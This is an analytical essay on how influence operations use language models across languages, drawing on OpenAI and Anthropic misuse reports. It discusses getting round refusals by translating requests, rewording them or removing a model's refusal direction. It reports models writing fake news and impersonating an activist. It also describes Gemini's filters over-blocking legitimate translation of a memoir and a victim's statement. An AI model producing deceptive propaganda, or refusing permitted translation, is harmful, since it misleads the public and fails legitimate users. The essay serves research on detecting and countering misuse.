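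AI has made it cheap to publish in many languages, but it is much harder to show that anyone reads the results. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of about 70 fake news sites, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some were the same story rewritten with opposite political slants for different countries. Most of the articles Anthropic found had little visible engagement, and it put the network in Category 2.

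The network may not have written only for human readers. It designed its articles to improve its sites' rankings in search engines, and text on the open web can also enter a model's training data, as scripted Chinese news did. Anthropic doesn't report whether the network's articles entered any training data.

The Rybar case shows that a tweet's text may matter little to how many people see it. A user generated seven English tweets from one prompt, and six accounts each posted one of them. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and got more than 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed, which came from an account with 827 followers. All the tweets were in the same language and came from the same model, so translation can't explain the difference. OpenAI reasonably concludes that the accounts' popularity was the more likely cause.

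Campaigns to place stories in established media seem to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A likely Chinese operation that OpenAI exposed in 2025 placed Spanish articles on news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador, and at least one article was marked as sponsored. An Iranian operation that OpenAI described in October 2026 used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

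Good translation probably helps operators place articles, since an editor is unlikely to accept one in broken Spanish. But an operation can do without a translation program altogether if it has people who already speak the language and know the country. The Russian half of the same case, a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, got the highest rating of any operation discussed here. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) lists it as Category 5, the first operation at that level that OpenAI had disrupted. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Much of what the centre published was research by local employees who apparently didn't know that they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that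 used ChatGPT* (2026).

State broadcasters also have the advantage of an existing audience. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users prepared material for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles, and a contractor used it to write in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service. One post that matched Claude's text had about 2,000 views, and some material for another outlet aired. Anthropic couldn't establish how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude, so the gain in reach is unknown.

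### Hiding where the author comes from

The Burke operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked mostly for English posts, and told it to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. ChatGPT did not write the articles on the Burke website, and one of them, about Germany, contained such a clue. It mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called their coalition of red, yellow and green parties the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light". OpenAI concludes that a machine translation from a Slavic language probably produced the phrase.

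One of the ChatGPT users had made the logo for a supposedly American Telegram channel whose profile contained the phrase "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Evidently, no fluent English speaker or good language model had checked the wording.

Besides using fluent English, the Burke website tried to appear legitimate by listing well-known academics as its experts and republishing other people's research. OpenAI found that 34 of a sample of 36 articles linked to those experts came from elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that at least three of the council's current or former experts appeared on the site and that none of them had heard of the institute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, also reports that researchers linked to the institute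 call the affiliation false.

The operators of the campaign against Takaichi seem to have corrected their Japanese. Their first hashtag, from late October 2025, meant roughly "right-wing symbiont". In November, accounts posting the same memes used a more natural Japanese phrasing with the same meaning. OpenAI thinks the same operators probably made the change. The new wording may have seemed more authentic to Japanese readers, though hardly any of them saw it.

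Some operators also try to hide that a machine wrote the text. A user who probably worked from Russia and wrote about African politics asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and to avoid long dashes, which many readers associate with AI. A Ghanaian site published one of the articles with its dashes removed, which garbled the text.

A model can also keep up a disguise in conversation, which is harder than translating an article. In an operation that Anthropic linked to an Iranian opposition group, Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style, and chatted in Persian with his contacts. In a separate espionage case, a Chinese-aligned user who knew no Arabic tried to recruit Uyghurs in Syria. Claude translated the replies as they arrived and wrote the user's messages in the regional dialect, so a Syrian reader might not have noticed anything foreign in the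 wording.

Translation hides much less from the company that runs the model. The people behind another set of banned accounts claimed to work for a firm in Hong Kong, where people normally write traditional Chinese characters. They prompted ChatGPT in the simplified characters of mainland China, and OpenAI took this as a sign of where they really were. An operator could avoid leaving that clue by prompting in English, but would have to write the English without help.

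There is therefore good evidence that operators use language models to try to hide their origin. It is much less clear whether this works, because the published cases cover only operators whom investigators identified, often by other means, and leave out any who hid successfully. A better test would mix posts by native speakers with posts by foreign operators, some translated by ordinary machine translation and some produced by a language model, and count how many of the foreign posts readers could identify.

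### Languages that platforms moderate less

Operators may plausibly look for badly moderated languages, because automated moderation works better in some languages than in others, as Sabadin and colleagues found for hateful texts. But the accuracy of a text classifier doesn't show how quickly Facebook or X removes a fake account that posts in Hindi, because platforms also use human moderators, reports from users and ways of spotting linked accounts.

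It is also hard to tell why an operator chose a language. Someone who wants to influence people in rural Bangladesh has to use Bengali, however well platforms moderate it. Anthropic found a single operator in Bangladesh who used Claude to produce at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 false stories in Bengali supporting the Awami League. Videos based on this material appeared on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. The operator boasted that nobody knew the news was fake and wanted the stories to be simple enough for villagers. Those comments are about what the audience would believe, and Anthropic does not report that the operator expected weaker moderation in Bengali.

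An internal document recommending a language because platforms remove less content in it would be clear evidence that operators choose languages to avoid moderation. The first of the two Chinese clusters that OpenAI described left a roughly similar document, a report on how to run Facebook accounts without losing them. OpenAI says the report recommended believable personas, backup accounts and keeping the accounts' activities separate, but does not mention the choice of language. Some users in the Rudnev campaign asked ChatGPT for content that would comply with the rules of Meta, Facebook's owner.

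Operators spread their activity over many platforms. The Chinese user who worked on the Takaichi campaign claimed that one unit made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, got over 300 shares or comments. The same user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the Takaichi campaign's accounts within days. If that is true, moderation outside English was good enough to disrupt at least this campaign, though there is a lot of data in Japanese and the accounts also posted in English.

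Poor moderation can also help an operator by removing too much. The same user described provoking the Chinese dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted Hui's account as of November 2025, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints were the reason. A moderation system that misclassifies Chinese insults or jokes might be easier to deceive this way, but the case doesn't show that language played a part.

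### Refused requests

Three cases show what happened when a model refused to help an operator. In the best documented case, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. The user stopped for a while, then asked it at the end of the month to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six topics in the original plan, so the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

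OpenAI doesn't say which tool, if any, replaced ChatGPT. But the user's other reports described extensive use of AI for monitoring, translation and writing, mainly with models that the operators ran on their own computers. One report named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese models with public parameters.

In the data centre case, ChatGPT wrote comments on electricity prices but refused to write inflammatory attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. OpenAI doesn't report what the operators did next. In the third case, a Turkish company used Claude to build a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Claude refused several requests and identified one document as political defamation. Anthropic reports that the operator responded by negotiating milder wording and kept working towards the same goal.

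The company did not report that any influence operator translated a refused request and tried again, either in these cases or in the other operations described above. Many researchers have shown, however, that translation can get round a refusal.

The Bangladeshi operation comes closest to using a language to get round safety training. Claude wrote hundreds of false stories in Bengali for an operator whose program was named "fake_news_3.py". In 2023, GPT-4 refused less reliably in Bengali than in English. Weaker safeguards in Bengali might have helped the operator, but Anthropic doesn't report that Claude refused the same requests in English, and the operator needed Bengali stories anyway. Claude also wrote fabricated news for the French agency's sites, which published in about 20 languages, so Bengali may have made no difference. Running the operator's prompts again in English would show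 whether it did.

### Why operators may not translate refused requests

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that operators seldom get refusals. The data centre campaign posted comments about rising electricity costs beside links to genuine news stories. Many Americans hold the same opinions, and a request for such a comment is harmless if it comes from one of them. The deception lay in who posted the comments and how many accounts they used. A single request usually contains no sign of this, so there is no reason for a model to refuse it in any language.

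Operators who get a refusal can use another model. The Takaichi campaign is the best evidence for this, since the organisation behind it already had a model of its own. An operator with access to a model's parameters could also erase the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did. A plan written in Chinese by a Chinese model would also be better than one obtained by translating into Zulu and back.

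Other evidence for switching is weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that operators increasingly use several models. In one of its cases, which OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) also describes, a Russian operation used other companies' tools to make videos, but it may have chosen them because they made better videos. The two Chinese clusters of June 2026 used ChatGPT when they could presumably have used a Chinese model, and OpenAI doesn't know why. Operators evidently consider more than refusals when they choose a model.

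The third possibility is that operators do translate refused requests and the companies miss it. The second attempt might come from another account, and the Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts. If the attempt succeeded, no second refusal would attract attention. An automated filter might also fail to detect the request, as many guards do in African languages. A company might also notice a translated attempt but consider it too minor to publish.

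If 5% of operators translated refused requests and the companies detected and reported this half the time, each published case would have a 2.5% chance of including an example, and 15 independent cases would have a 68% chance (0.975¹⁵) of including none. If half of the operators did it, that chance would fall to about 1% (0.75¹⁵). The lack of examples in the published cases is therefore evidence against routine use, provided that the companies would often notice it, but only weak evidence against occasional use.

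The first explanation probably accounts for most of the cases, because most of the text operators requested was unremarkable on its own. The second fits the Takaichi campaign, although the operator of the Malaysian platform kept using Claude after it refused and softened the wording instead. Companies could test the third by searching their logs for refused requests that reappeared soon afterwards in another language, including from other accounts, but none of these reports includes a count of such requests.

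This also limits what influence operations can show about other misuse. Someone who wants dangerous technical information may be refused much more often than someone who wants a political comment, and may have no other capable model to use. The absence of translated requests among propagandists is therefore not evidence that such a person wouldn't try them.

### Refusing to translate

If developers made models refuse to translate harmful or suspicious text, they would also block legitimate users, because the same request can come from an operator, a journalist or a victim. In one fraud that OpenAI described in February, criminals posed as lawyers and most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets. Many immigrants make similar requests when they write to a real lawyer. OpenAI's October 2025 report places translation in a "gray zone" of tasks that are innocent or abusive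 depending on the context.

*LLMs for Translation* (Tekgürler, 2025) shows that filters that ignore context can block the translation of historical texts. The study used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the memoirs of Osman Agha, an Ottoman prisoner of war held in Austria for 11 years, who completed them in 1724. Of 755 sentences in Ottoman Turkish, Gemini left 208 untranslated on the first attempt. A second attempt recovered 34 of them, but the other 174, or 23% of the total, stayed blocked.

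Ottoman Turkish is an extinct language with few digital texts, so the filters might have misclassified it. To check this, Tekgürler repeated the test with a German translation of the memoirs. Gemini still left 328 of 1,699 sentences (19%) untranslated, and the filters blocked them for broadly similar reasons, so the subject matter seems to have caused most of the blocking. The blocked passages included descriptions of war, captivity and sexual assault, which one would expect in a prisoner's memoirs.

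Language did cause some of the errors. The filters flagged one sentence for all four of Gemini's categories of harm, including sexual content, although it described a beating and a visit to a blacksmith. Tekgürler traces this to the word *kerhâne*, which means a brothel in modern Turkish but meant any workplace in Ottoman. With the filters off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge", so the filters had blocked a sentence that the model could translate.

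Switching off the adjustable filters didn't remove every block. Gemini also refused to translate a Turkish test sentence in which a 15-year-old girl says she has been sexually assaulted. A girl who needed to tell that to a doctor or the police in another country would have got no help from it. In a long document, the omission might go unnoticed, because software can skip a blocked sentence. Tekgürler points out that a missing sentence is harder to spot than a mistranslation.

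The study covers one book and a model that Google has since replaced, so current models may block much less. But the difficulty would remain, because an accurate translation of a threat, a description of a war crime or propaganda has to contain the harmful words. A model that refused to translate such text would also hinder safety researchers and filters that translate text before classifying it, since both rely on accurate translations.

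Refusing to translate would do little to stop operators. They could use an ordinary translation program, as somebody apparently did for the Burke website, or run a model on their own computers. They could also describe in Russian or Chinese the English post they want, as most already do, which leaves no finished text for the model to refuse to translate.

OpenAI and Anthropic found these operations mostly by looking at behaviour across many requests and posts. OpenAI traced AI-generated social media posts to the Burke Institute, and Anthropic linked the French agency's 70 sites through their shared hosting. This approach can catch an operator even if each of its requests is harmless, and it leaves other people free to translate what they like. But it usually works only after the operation has begun to publish, and a banned operator can open new accounts or move to a model that nobody monitors.
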